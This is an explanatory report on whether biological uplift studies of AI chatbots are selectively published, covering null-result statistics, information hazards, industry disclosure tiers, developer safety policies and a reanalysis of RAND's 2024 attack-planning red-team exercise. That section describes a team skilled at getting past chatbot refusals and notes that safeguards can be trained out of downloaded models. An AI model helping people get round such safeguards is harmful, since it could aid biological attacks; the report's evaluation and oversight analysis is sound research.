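# Selective publication of AI biological uplift results and how to correct for it

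## What uplift studies measure and why results may be withheld

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with AI than with only the internet or other ordinary resources. An uplift study measures this by comparing people who have AI with a control group who do not. In biology, governments and AI developers use such studies to judge whether a chatbot could help someone with little training carry out dangerous work. The results can affect which models companies release and with what safeguards.

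Most people outside those organisations see only the published results. Researchers can safely publish a finding that AI makes little difference, but they may withhold a finding that it makes a large difference because they worry it could help an attacker. If enough of them do this, the public record will look more reassuring than the research behind it. Nobody has yet established whether this has happened, and other pressures would skew the record the other way.

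### How an uplift study works

Suppose a researcher randomly splits twenty volunteers with no laboratory training into two groups of ten. One group can use a chatbot and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and an assessor who does not know which group a volunteer belongs to marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If four people succeed with the chatbot and two succeed without it, the measured uplift is 20 percentage points, or a doubling of the success rate.

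The control group matters because a volunteer who gets a correct answer to a hard question from a chatbot might have found the same answer with a web search. Random assignment matters because volunteers who chose their own group might differ in skill or enthusiasm, and the researcher could mistake that difference for an effect of AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a wet-lab study, meaning that participants did physical laboratory work. The study assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people), over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks. The main measure was whether participants completed a sequence of three tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

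*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that control participants may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that performance bonuses give them a reason to. Participants who share a laboratory may also learn from each other. Both problems tend to shrink the measured gap between the groups, which makes a study look more reassuring than it should. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, and only four of the 76 controls later reported occasional AI use. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

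*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these experiments, finds that leading organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK government's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. The AI developer OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, which involves no comparison between people. Two documents that both report "low uplift" may therefore refer to different measurements.

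### What a null result means

In the invented experiment, four people succeeded with AI and two without. Chance could easily have produced that gap. The p-value is how often a gap at least that large would appear if AI made no difference. Here a common test (Fisher's exact test) gives a p-value of about 0.63, or roughly 63 of every 100 such experiments. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this is a null result, meaning one with no statistically significant difference.

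A null result does not show that there is no difference. The volunteers with AI did twice as well, but the experiment was too small to show whether that was luck. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty by giving the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. (If researchers computed 95% intervals in many valid studies, about 95% of them would contain the true effect.) For the twenty volunteers, the interval runs from about 19 percentage points worse with AI to about 59 points better. Readers seem to draw sounder conclusions from a range than from a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, people who see intervals are less likely to declare an effect definitely present or absent.

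Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose AI doubles the success rate in the example, from 20% to 40%. With ten people in each group, the same test would reach significance only about 6% of the time, and the other 94% of experiments would end in a null result despite the real effect. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would take about 90 people in each group.

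*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human uplift studies published since 2023, including two laboratory studies with only eight and ten participants. The researchers who ran the ten-person pilot argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that not knowing the ideal sample size does not make smaller studies sufficient.

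Even with 153 participants, the study by Hong and colleagues was too small. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished the sequence that the study had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The p-value was 0.759, and the confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut completion by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the likely effect at about 1.4 times, though its range also included no effect. "No significant difference" is a correct summary of the main measure, but it leaves out the signs of a modest benefit in the pooled analysis.

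Behavioural scientists mostly guard against false alarms, but safety research should arguably reverse that priority. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that missing a danger is worse here than raising a false alarm, and asks for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. It also asks researchers who want to call a model safe to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies inside limits they set beforehand. Passing this test is much harder than getting a p-value above 0.05.

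Several null results together are not necessarily reassuring either. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10. None is significant alone, but a standard method of combining them gives a p-value of 0.01. They also point out that every p-value depends on the easily overlooked assumption that nobody chose the result for presentation because of how it came out. A large p-value may have been published because it was large, which would violate that assumption.

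### Why a true finding can be hazardous

The standard term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), whose paper *Information Hazards* defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The obvious examples are specific data, such as the blueprint for a weapon. A general idea can also be hazardous, because showing that something is possible may persuade others to try it.

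An attention hazard is subtler because it can arise even when every fact involved is already public. An attacker has many possible methods to choose from, most of them poor, so anyone who points to a promising one shortens the search. On this view, the sentence "AI greatly improves novices' performance on this kind of work" could be hazardous even without technical detail.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases that fit the description, though it does not use Bostrom's term. Japan took the international repudiation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and began its own programme. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start one too.

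How far this applies to uplift results is debatable, and careful people can reach different decisions about the same result. Lewis and colleagues judge information by how much capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available. Newspapers, governments and AI companies have discussed AI and biological weapons for years, so one more alarming headline may add little. Bostrom would reply that repetition makes an idea more salient. But he also warns that clumsy secrecy backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that information about the size of a hazard is highly valuable to defenders, and uplift studies are meant to provide it.

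### Which way publication bias runs

In most of science, null results are the ones that go unpublished. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used language models to extract information from 101,475 political science articles published since 2010. Of the 39,820 that used statistics, 94% reported a significant finding in the abstract and 1.7% reported only null findings.

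They estimated how many tests should come out null, generously assuming that three quarters of the effects researchers look for are real and that the average test has 25% power. Under these assumptions, about 19% of all tests would detect a real effect and another 1% would be false positives, leaving 80% null. They estimated that significant results must be ten to a hundred times as likely as null ones to be published. The exact ratio depends on the assumptions, and the data can't be used to determine how much of the gap comes from editors rejecting null results and how much from authors never submitting them. Either way, published effects are on average larger than true ones.

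The rule for deciding what to publish greatly affects how often published results are significant. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology, where 96% of standard articles and 44% of registered reports had significant results. Journals accept registered reports before anyone knows the outcome.

Norms against publishing hazardous findings could reverse the usual bias toward significant results, because a significant uplift result is the one more likely to be hazardous. *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) provides a small precedent from an unrelated field, animal behaviour. It examined 250 articles on experiments in which researchers had checked whether their randomly assigned groups differed at the start. A significant difference is unwelcome in such a check because it casts doubt on the experiment. Chance alone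 should have produced one in about 5% of the articles, or 12 or 13, but only four reported any. Researchers had probably left out checks that found a difference. This evidence concerns minor tests within papers rather than whole studies, so it shows only that selection can favour null results when researchers have a reason to prefer them.

### The claim, and five things a publisher can withhold

In this report, a result is reassuring if people read it as showing little or no dangerous uplift, and alarming if they read it as showing substantial uplift. The report examines the claim that organisations that run biological uplift studies are more likely to publish a reassuring result than an alarming one of similar quality, and that the public record therefore understates how much AI helps.

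The published record is biased towards low uplift only if disclosure depends on results. A company that keeps all its biological testing private reduces the amount of published evidence but does not bias it. A review before publication does not prove bias either. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing the trial by Hong and colleagues and authorised it, but this does not show that the board would have refused a more alarming version. Similarly, RAND published a null result in January 2024, and no known document shows that it would have withheld the opposite finding. Some studies must also have found alarming results, or there would have been none to withhold. Ordinary publication bias may still favour striking results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, openly reports a roughly fourfold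 gain.

It also matters what exactly a publisher holds back. There are five possibilities:

- That a study took place. Readers cannot count a study they have never heard of.
- The headline finding, meaning the study's overall conclusion. A developer might announce that it tested a model for biological risk without reporting how the test came out.
- The size of the effect. "Some uplift" could describe a 10% improvement or a tenfold one.
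- The methods, such as who took part, what they had to do and how assessors scored it.
- The raw material, such as the full task texts, individual scores and transcripts of conversations with the AI.

If publishers hide a study's existence, main finding or effect size more often when the results are alarming, they directly bias readers' estimates of uplift. Withholding methods or raw material does not directly bias those estimates, but it prevents readers from checking them. For example, a reader who does not know how many people took part cannot tell whether a null result occurred because the chatbot did not help or because the study was too small to detect that it did.

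The technical detail that could help an attacker is mostly in the methods and raw material. A publisher worried only about this detail can withhold it and still report the conclusion and the size of the effect, but concern about attention hazards is a reason to withhold the conclusion itself. Industry reporting tiers, which sort findings by who should receive them, are one attempt to decide in advance what to withhold.

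Withholding detail also makes claims harder to check. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the methods and results of most such evaluations as often very opaque, and doubts that concern about hazards fully explains this. Lewis and colleagues recount an example from biology. In 2013, researchers published the discovery of a new toxin that they said existing antitoxins could not neutralise, but withheld the genetic sequence for safety. Few groups could then work on the problem, and when other laboratories eventually obtained samples, their tests contradicted the claim.

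## Identifying which results a publisher would withhold

A disclosure rule is the policy, written or not, that determines which results an organisation publishes, in how much detail and when. A reader who knows the rule can ask what the public would have seen if a study had come out the other way. If the public would have seen just as much, that publisher's record needs no correction for withholding. If an alarming result would have appeared later, in less detail or not at all, disclosure is results-dependent, and the lack of alarming results from that publisher is only weak evidence that it found none.

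Readers can piece the rule together from industry guidelines, from developers' safety policies and from what a publisher has done before.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), it divides the contents of a biological safety test into eighteen kinds of information and recommends an audience for each. An asterisk marks the kinds whose audience may change with the result. (Benchmarks, in the table below, are standard sets of questions for testing AI models.)

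| Audience | What to share | Marked as dependent on results |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question; scientific domain; outline of methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; who took part; models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of the threats considered; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results; techniques for boosting the model's performance | Everything except detailed methods |
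| Private recipients, such as the model's developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses of a model; training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

Eight of the eighteen kinds, including the main findings, have an asterisk. Footnotes add two more in weaker terms. Depending on what a group found, it may keep the biological sub-field private or describe the participants only in general terms.

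Under these tiers, the public would still learn a fair amount about an uplift study. The Frontier Model Forum wants public reports to state how the human participants performed, how much training they had and whether there are concerns about statistical power. It wants detailed methods to stay private or within trusted networks whatever the result, so this restriction does not favour reassuring studies.

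The Forum describes the tiers as its member companies' preliminary thinking and the recommendations as general rather than absolute, so a member could depart from them without breaking a promise. The tiers and recommendations date from March 2025, more than a year after RAND published its null result, so they cannot have influenced RAND's decision to publish.

### How the result changes the detail

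The Frontier Model Forum's guideline briefly discusses information whose release depends on results. It reports that some experts want more transparency about everything when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model has crossed a capability threshold (a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards), researchers "may choose to keep the majority of potentially-harmful information private". They might publish only something general, such as the overall risk level.

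There are good reasons to treat the two outcomes differently. If a model cannot do a dangerous task, a description of the test is of little use to an attacker. A claim that a model is safe also helps a company justify releasing it, so outsiders need to check that claim more than they need to check an admission of danger.

Withholding the numbers behind alarming results can distort the record even if every publisher reports its headline finding. Suppose ten equally good studies measure how many times more often people succeed with AI than without it. Six find a ratio of 1.1 and publish it, while four find a ratio of 3 and publish only the words "high risk". A reader who counts headlines will learn, correctly, that four of the ten studies were alarming, but a reader who averages the published ratios will get 1.1, when the average across all ten is about 1.9. When publishers withhold numbers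 in this way, counting headlines is more reliable than averaging published effects.

Only "some experts" want more detail on safety claims, though, and the Forum allows researchers to withhold detail on alarming results but does not tell them to. Two companies could therefore both follow the guideline and leave very different published records.

### When the headline goes too

The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing the main findings by default, except those that confirm a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness in a model, which may be too sensitive for the public. It also recommends that researchers whose results point to an exploitable weakness wait to publish until someone has fixed it. More generally, it advises teams to consider the outcome and the severity of the risk when deciding what to disclose.

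How much these exceptions exclude from publication depends on what counts as an exploitable weakness. On a narrow reading, it is a particular technique for getting harmful output from a particular model. Researchers could then publish a finding such as "novices did three times better with this chatbot", because it reveals no such technique. But the Forum's example of a weakness is a tendency to output hazardous information, and a chatbot that substantially helps novices with dangerous work has that tendency almost by definition. On this broader reading, the exceptions could cover most alarming uplift results. Even a statement that some unnamed model is exploitable would then go only to trusted networks, where the Forum places such statements.

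The guideline is also inconsistent about naming models. The Forum recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help reduce the risk. Elsewhere, it recommends against naming any model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, and makes no exception for public models. If an alarming result is published without the model's name, readers can't tell whether it applies to a chatbot that millions of people use.

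Withholding alarming results until the problem is fixed makes the public record too reassuring in the meantime, because reassuring results need no fix and can be published immediately. Suppose a laboratory completes one reassuring and one alarming study every month, publishes the reassuring one at once and holds the alarming one for a year. After twelve months, the public has seen twelve reassuring studies and no alarming ones. The Frontier Model Forum gives 12 months as an example of how long researchers might keep a specific weakness private. By then the developer may have replaced the model. If the developer let anyone download the model, it cannot recall the copies, so a complete fix may never come.

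### What developers had promised by 2026

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations and its reasons for going ahead for each major deployment. It may redact or summarise results where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Under a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also publishes details when it launches a model, either in a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, or in other reporting.

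Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its released models every three to six months. It promises to include test results and to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. It may redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. OpenAI makes no such promise in the matching passage of its framework. The table of contents in Anthropic's first Risk Report under this system lists an "Appendix redacted", so readers know that something is missing.

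Anthropic is required to bring in outside reviewers only when a Risk Report covers a model that passes the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that outsiders could not properly assess the conclusions. Redacting a biological result does not by itself trigger this requirement. The reviewers can see almost everything in the report and publicly judge the redactions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

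OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosure promises mainly cover models they release. The most alarming results are the most likely to stop a release, so they can fall outside both promises even though neither company wrote a rule for hiding them. Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model gives novices dangerous help, and the company shelves the model. OpenAI's promise would not cover the result, because it applies to major deployments. Anthropic's reports cover some internal models, but only where the added risk comes from automated research or from an AI acting against its developer's intentions, so a purely biological finding would not qualify.

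A company can still choose to publish an alarming result quickly, even before it launches the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which was not about biology, announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A reader therefore needs the version of the framework that was in force when a particular study appeared.

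Organisations that test other people's models may have to negotiate what they can publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. Such terms need not prevent assessors from publishing alarming results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported that the model had exceeded all expert human scores on its tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later model, came with a public technical report containing every benchmark score and a full description of the methods. Both evaluations tested the models themselves and were not uplift studies.

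In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, published test results for five language models without naming them, as Epoch AI notes. Leaving out every name, whatever the model's score, does not favour reassuring results, but it prevents readers from connecting a finding to a product or comparing it with the developer's own tests. As of June 2025, Epoch AI knew of no public information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had carried out biological risk tests.

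### Motives other than hazard

Charitably, companies may leave out details because they fear creating information or attention hazards. Openly admitting a risk might even tempt some people to test the chatbot out of curiosity. Epoch AI doubts that hazards explain everything, because companies also leave out details that seem harmless. Its main example is an Anthropic trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic set one of its danger thresholds at five times the score of people who had only the internet, and reported that score as 25%. The threshold would therefore be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, and it is hard to see how that range would help anyone build a weapon. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI had not specified whether the people who tried to break the safeguards on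 two of its models were experts.

Money is one possible reason for withholding a result. Epoch AI points out that a company that reports a dangerous capability may have to add safeguards that slow down its product, which gives it an incentive to test or report too little. This incentive does not show that any particular company has hidden a result.

Commercial secrecy mostly removes methods and training details from the record, and there is no obvious reason for it to affect alarming studies more than reassuring ones. Legal caution and public relations, like fear of hazards, tend to keep alarming results unpublished. A company's lawyers have little reason to object to the sentence "our model gave no significant help", but they would probably object to a statement that a product already on sale might help someone to kill people.

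Shortage of staff time may instead lead publishers to withhold null results. Writing up a study for the public takes weeks that researchers could spend on the next one, and a null result is easy to postpone. Organisations that fund biosecurity work face the same demand on staff time, and may also worry about their relations with donors. A group whose funding depends on public concern about biological risk has some incentive to publicise alarming results. Readers who assume that every unpublished result is alarming will therefore overcorrect.

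A publisher's response to an offer of confidential review can help tell these motives apart. A company worried about hazards or trade secrets could let an independent auditor read the full tests in confidence and publish a verdict. One worried about bad publicity would have little reason to agree, because the verdict might create that publicity.

### The debate over secrecy in biosecurity

Some disclosure rules are unwritten habits. Junior biosecurity researchers often learn what not to discuss from senior colleagues, who disagree about what is hazardous. Critics within the field say this produces deference. Junior researchers cannot easily question a decision to keep something secret without repeating the secret, and senior colleagues cannot always explain the decision without spreading the secret further. Policy advice has the same problem, since officials have reason to distrust a recommendation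 from advisers who will not explain the threat behind it.

Few people in this debate want to publish everything. They mostly disagree about what to withhold and who should decide. Some funders think the field could discuss its strategies and goals much more openly without going near dangerous detail. Others want a written manual on hazardous information, or a trusted person whom newcomers could ask before they publish.

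Professional reviewers also disagree. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described a joint project with Microsoft that tested the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The companies found that AI design tools could defeat some of this software, and they published a report only after extensive discussion and review. Diggans said that reviewers' opinions had reflected their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers can have an outsized influence, because authors tend to remove information until everyone is satisfied.

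Suppose five reviewers can each veto a detail, and each would approve it 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five would approve it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and ten reviewers would all approve it about 11% of the time. Real reviewers share some of the same views, so the drop would usually be smaller. But giving more people a veto can only reduce what is published, and reviewers have more to object to in an alarming result than in a null one.

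At the same workshop, however, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, said the company's outside experts had agreed fairly easily about the risks of releasing a model. This may be because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued for openness by default, with controlled access only where there is a very specific need. Diggans wanted more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. Such norms would let readers predict what reviewers would remove.

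### Questions to ask a publisher

Written rules leave a good deal unsaid, so a reader or policymaker may need to ask the publisher directly.

- Did you commit to publishing before you knew the result? An advance commitment is the best protection against results-dependent disclosure, provided that it covers the effect size as well as the headline. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, the outside assessor set out what it expected to publish before it began work. That project concerns deception and similar behaviour in AI models, but a biological study could do the same.
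- What triggers publication? If the answer is a product launch, ask what happens to results for models that never launch.
- How long did you hold this result, and would you have held the opposite result for as long? In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company includes publication and disclosure periods among its protocols for working with four outside groups.
- Who could remove material or block publication, and did they know the result when they decided? A reviewer who approves the publication plan before the study starts cannot favour one outcome over the other.
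- Do you mark every omission and give a reason for it? If not, readers cannot tell a short report from a heavily cut one.
- Has anyone independent read the full version, and may they criticise it in public? According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that the group could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work there.
- How many studies of this kind have you started, and how many have you reported? A publisher can answer with two numbers and no hazardous detail.
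- Have you published an alarming result before? After a null result, any publisher can say that it would have released the opposite finding. An earlier alarming result, published with its effect size, is much better evidence.

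## Reading a published null result: the RAND study of January 2024

In January 2024, RAND published a null result on whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. The study is good for practicing how to read null results, because RAND included the scores of all twelve main teams and readers can check the conclusion against them.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest) reports a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of attackers. Participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work, so the study measured uplift in planning only.

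### Twelve teams, four scenarios

The main comparison involved twelve teams of three. RAND wrote four scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and a different language model, LLM A or LLM B. RAND did not name the models, which dated from summer 2023. It assigned teams to scenarios and tools at random, and gave them seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member.

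These teams had some expertise. RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. The participants all came from RAND or Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity company that also helped design and run the study.

Eight experts judged the plans, four on biology and four on security and operations. They scored each plan from 1 (unworkable because of catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless), and a score of 7 or above counted as satisfactory. The experts first scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained it first, then the expert who had given the highest explained theirs, and after the discussion everyone submitted a final score. RAND does not state whether the experts knew which teams had used AI. Two of the experts worked for RAND and two for Gryphon, so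 these four may also have known some of the participants.

RAND's main measure, viability, combines the two kinds of score in a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

An attack needs both its biology and its operations to work, and a geometric mean penalises a plan that is strong on one and weak on the other. In the third scenario, the team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology. An ordinary average would be 2.88, but the geometric mean is 2.37. An unusual measure like this one can shape a result, so readers have reason to check its effect. Here, ordinary averages give almost exactly the same gap between the teams with AI and those without, so the choice of measure did not shape the result.

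### What the scores can rule out

The table gives the average difference between the teams with AI and the internet-only teams. A minus sign means the teams with AI did worse.

| Teams compared with internet only | Viability | Biology | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models together | −0.22 (p = 0.64) | −0.75 (p = 0.37) | +0.31 (p = 0.41) |
| LLM A | +0.12 (p = 0.87) | −0.50 (p = 0.68) | +0.88 (p = 0.14) |
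| LLM B | −0.56 (p = 0.25) | −1.00 (p = 0.22) | −0.25 (p = 0.56) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The average viability score was 3.30 with AI and 3.52 without it. No plan came close to satisfactory. The best of the twelve scored 5.11 and the worst 1.98, and both came from teams with AI.

Although 36 people worked on these plans, the comparison has only twelve data points, eight with AI and four without. RAND does not report a confidence interval, but its scores are enough to calculate one. For viability, the 95% interval runs from about 1.25 points worse with AI to about 0.80 points better. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a large average benefit for teams like these, but provides little evidence about a small one. Even an improvement of 0.80 would have raised the average plan only to about 4.3, which on RAND's scale still means a plan with multiple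 flaws. This is more reassuring than the p-value alone, but an attacker needs only one exceptional plan, which an average can hide.

RAND reported that the study could detect a difference of about 1.0 point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Both figures are slightly optimistic. A measured gap of about 1.0 is roughly the smallest that would have been statistically significant. If AI truly improved plans by one point, the measured gap would fall below that threshold by chance about half the time, so the study had only about 50% power to detect such an improvement. For 80% power, the true improvement would have to be about 1.4 points. The detectable difference also shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many teams would reduce it from 1.0 to about 0.3, and reaching 0.22 would take about twenty times as many.

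With four control teams, one unusual team can shift the result. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and Mouton and colleagues suspect that it underperformed. Both teams with AI beat it. Excluding the fourth scenario widens the internet-only teams' overall lead from 0.22 points to about 0.57. RAND had no good reason to drop the scenario, but the result is imprecise, since removing one scenario more than doubles it.

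Publishing the scores also lets readers catch mistakes. For one of the extra teams described below, the two component scores imply a viability of about 1.94, but RAND's table gives 1.25. RAND also describes 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as 0.0001%, but the correct figure is about 0.017%. Neither error affects the main comparison, and readers can reproduce its p-value from the published scores.

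### Refusals and inability

A chatbot may fail to help because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it to refuse, and RAND's results don't separate these causes. LLM A declined many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it went back to ordinary web searches. One team found it "hard to even use as a research assistant". Another said it saved time but offered only what was already in the literature.

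LLM B answered more readily. Its teams complained instead about speed and accuracy, because useful answers came in small pieces and needed checking. Members of one team thought it might have slowed them down. The team using LLM B on the first scenario was pleased with the information it got but received the lowest viability score of the twelve, so users' opinions of a chatbot's help are evidently a poor guide to whether it helped.

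Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models. For LLM A, this conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a refusal does not show that a model could not have answered. They acknowledge that they did not test models without safeguards or models retrained for the purpose. Readers on the forum LessWrong made the same point under the post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. One commenter argued that the result applies better to models that a company runs on its own servers than to models that anyone can download, because users can train the safeguards out of a downloaded copy.

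RAND offers three more explanations for the null result. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's design may have kept teams from producing a realistic plan, and planning such an attack may be very hard. Mouton and colleagues point out that either of the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous.

### The three extra teams

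RAND also ran three teams outside the main comparison, all on the third scenario and all with AI. Two of them, which RAND calls crimson cells, had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Their plans ranked lowest and third-lowest of all fifteen. These scores do not measure uplift for beginners, because RAND had no internet-only team with the same background, and the crimson teams might have done even worse without AI.

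The result from the third extra team, the black cell, is easier to misread as alarming. RAND added this team partway through, after seeing the main teams struggle to get useful answers. Its members were highly experienced with language models, including getting past refusals, but lacked either biological or operational experience. The team scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams and 1.67 points above the internet-only team on the same scenario.

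It is tempting to conclude that chatbots are dangerous in skilled hands. There are several problems with that:

- The black cell had no matching team without AI. Nobody knows what these three people would have written with only the internet.
- Only four experts scored its plan, and it skipped the two-day discussion. That process lowered the other plans by more than 0.50 on average. A similar reduction would have brought the black cell to about 4.7, below the best of the main teams.
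- After studying the chat logs and talking to the team, RAND attributed the strong biology score to careful reading of published research on gain of function, which means giving an organism new or stronger abilities. The team did not rely on the model for the central tactics of its plan either.
- It was one team, and the teams differed a great deal.

RAND's attribution is a judgement rather than a measurement, and a chatbot could have helped in ways that left little trace in the logs, such as by suggesting what to read. But the black cell had no control team, so its results can't show whether the model helped. RAND concluded that who was in a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had AI.

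### Casagrande's account to the Senate forum

Seven weeks before RAND published, one of its collaborators described the study differently. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a forum organised by Senator Chuck Schumer on 6 December 2023 that groups with a language model had planned the operational aspects of an attack "significantly better" than groups without one. The scientific aspects, by this account, were not significantly different. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because the experiment had involved few teams. (The statement also covered Gryphon's own separate testing of AI models.)

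RAND's final report shows no statistically significant difference in operational scores between teams with and without AI. Teams with AI scored 0.31 points higher (p = 0.41), and teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher (p = 0.14).

The documents do not explain the discrepancy. Casagrande may have used "significantly" to mean "considerably", although the same sentence describes the scientific aspects as "not significantly different", which sounds statistical. Or the statement may have relied on provisional scores. The experts changed some of their scores after their meeting, and neither document gives its date. If the discussion lowered the operational scores of teams with AI more than those of the other teams, an early advantage could have shrunk.

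Casagrande could also have had a different comparison in mind. RAND's test treats the teams as two separate groups. Because every scenario had one team of each kind, an analyst could instead compare teams within each scenario, which removes the effect of differences in scenario difficulty. Applied to RAND's published operational scores for LLM A, that method gives a p-value of about 0.10. Counting only improvements as evidence would halve it to about 0.05. So a defensible change of method can bring the result to the edge of significance, but nothing in the statement indicates that anyone made this calculation, and the wording may just have been loose.

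The two accounts agree that teams with AI did better on operations and no better on biology. They disagree about whether chance could easily explain the operational advantage, and the published numbers suggest it could. RAND's table contains nine comparisons, and the one for LLM A on operations has the lowest p-value, 0.14. If AI made no difference and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.14 or below about 74% of the time. The comparisons overlap, so the real figure is lower, but the lowest of nine p-values will still often be this small by chance.

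Still, an advantage of 0.88 points on operations is not negligible, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 points worse to about 2.25 points better. Readers would miss this possible advantage if they saw only RAND's headline, and would think it was established if they read only Casagrande's statement. Mouton and colleagues printed the operational scores and discussed the result for LLM A, concluding that it might be random variation. Nothing in either document suggests that RAND changed a finding to make it more reassuring.

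### How the wording grew stronger

The most careful sentence in RAND's report is that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The key findings include the accurate statement that there was no statistically significant difference, but also the bolder claim about the capability frontier.

*Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter RAND sent on 25 January, was bolder still, telling readers that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". The study can't support that claim, because it could easily have missed a one-point improvement on a 9-point scale. The newsletter also suggested that current models did not increase the operational risk of an attack, although the exercise had covered only planning. It did add that research should continue as the technology developed.

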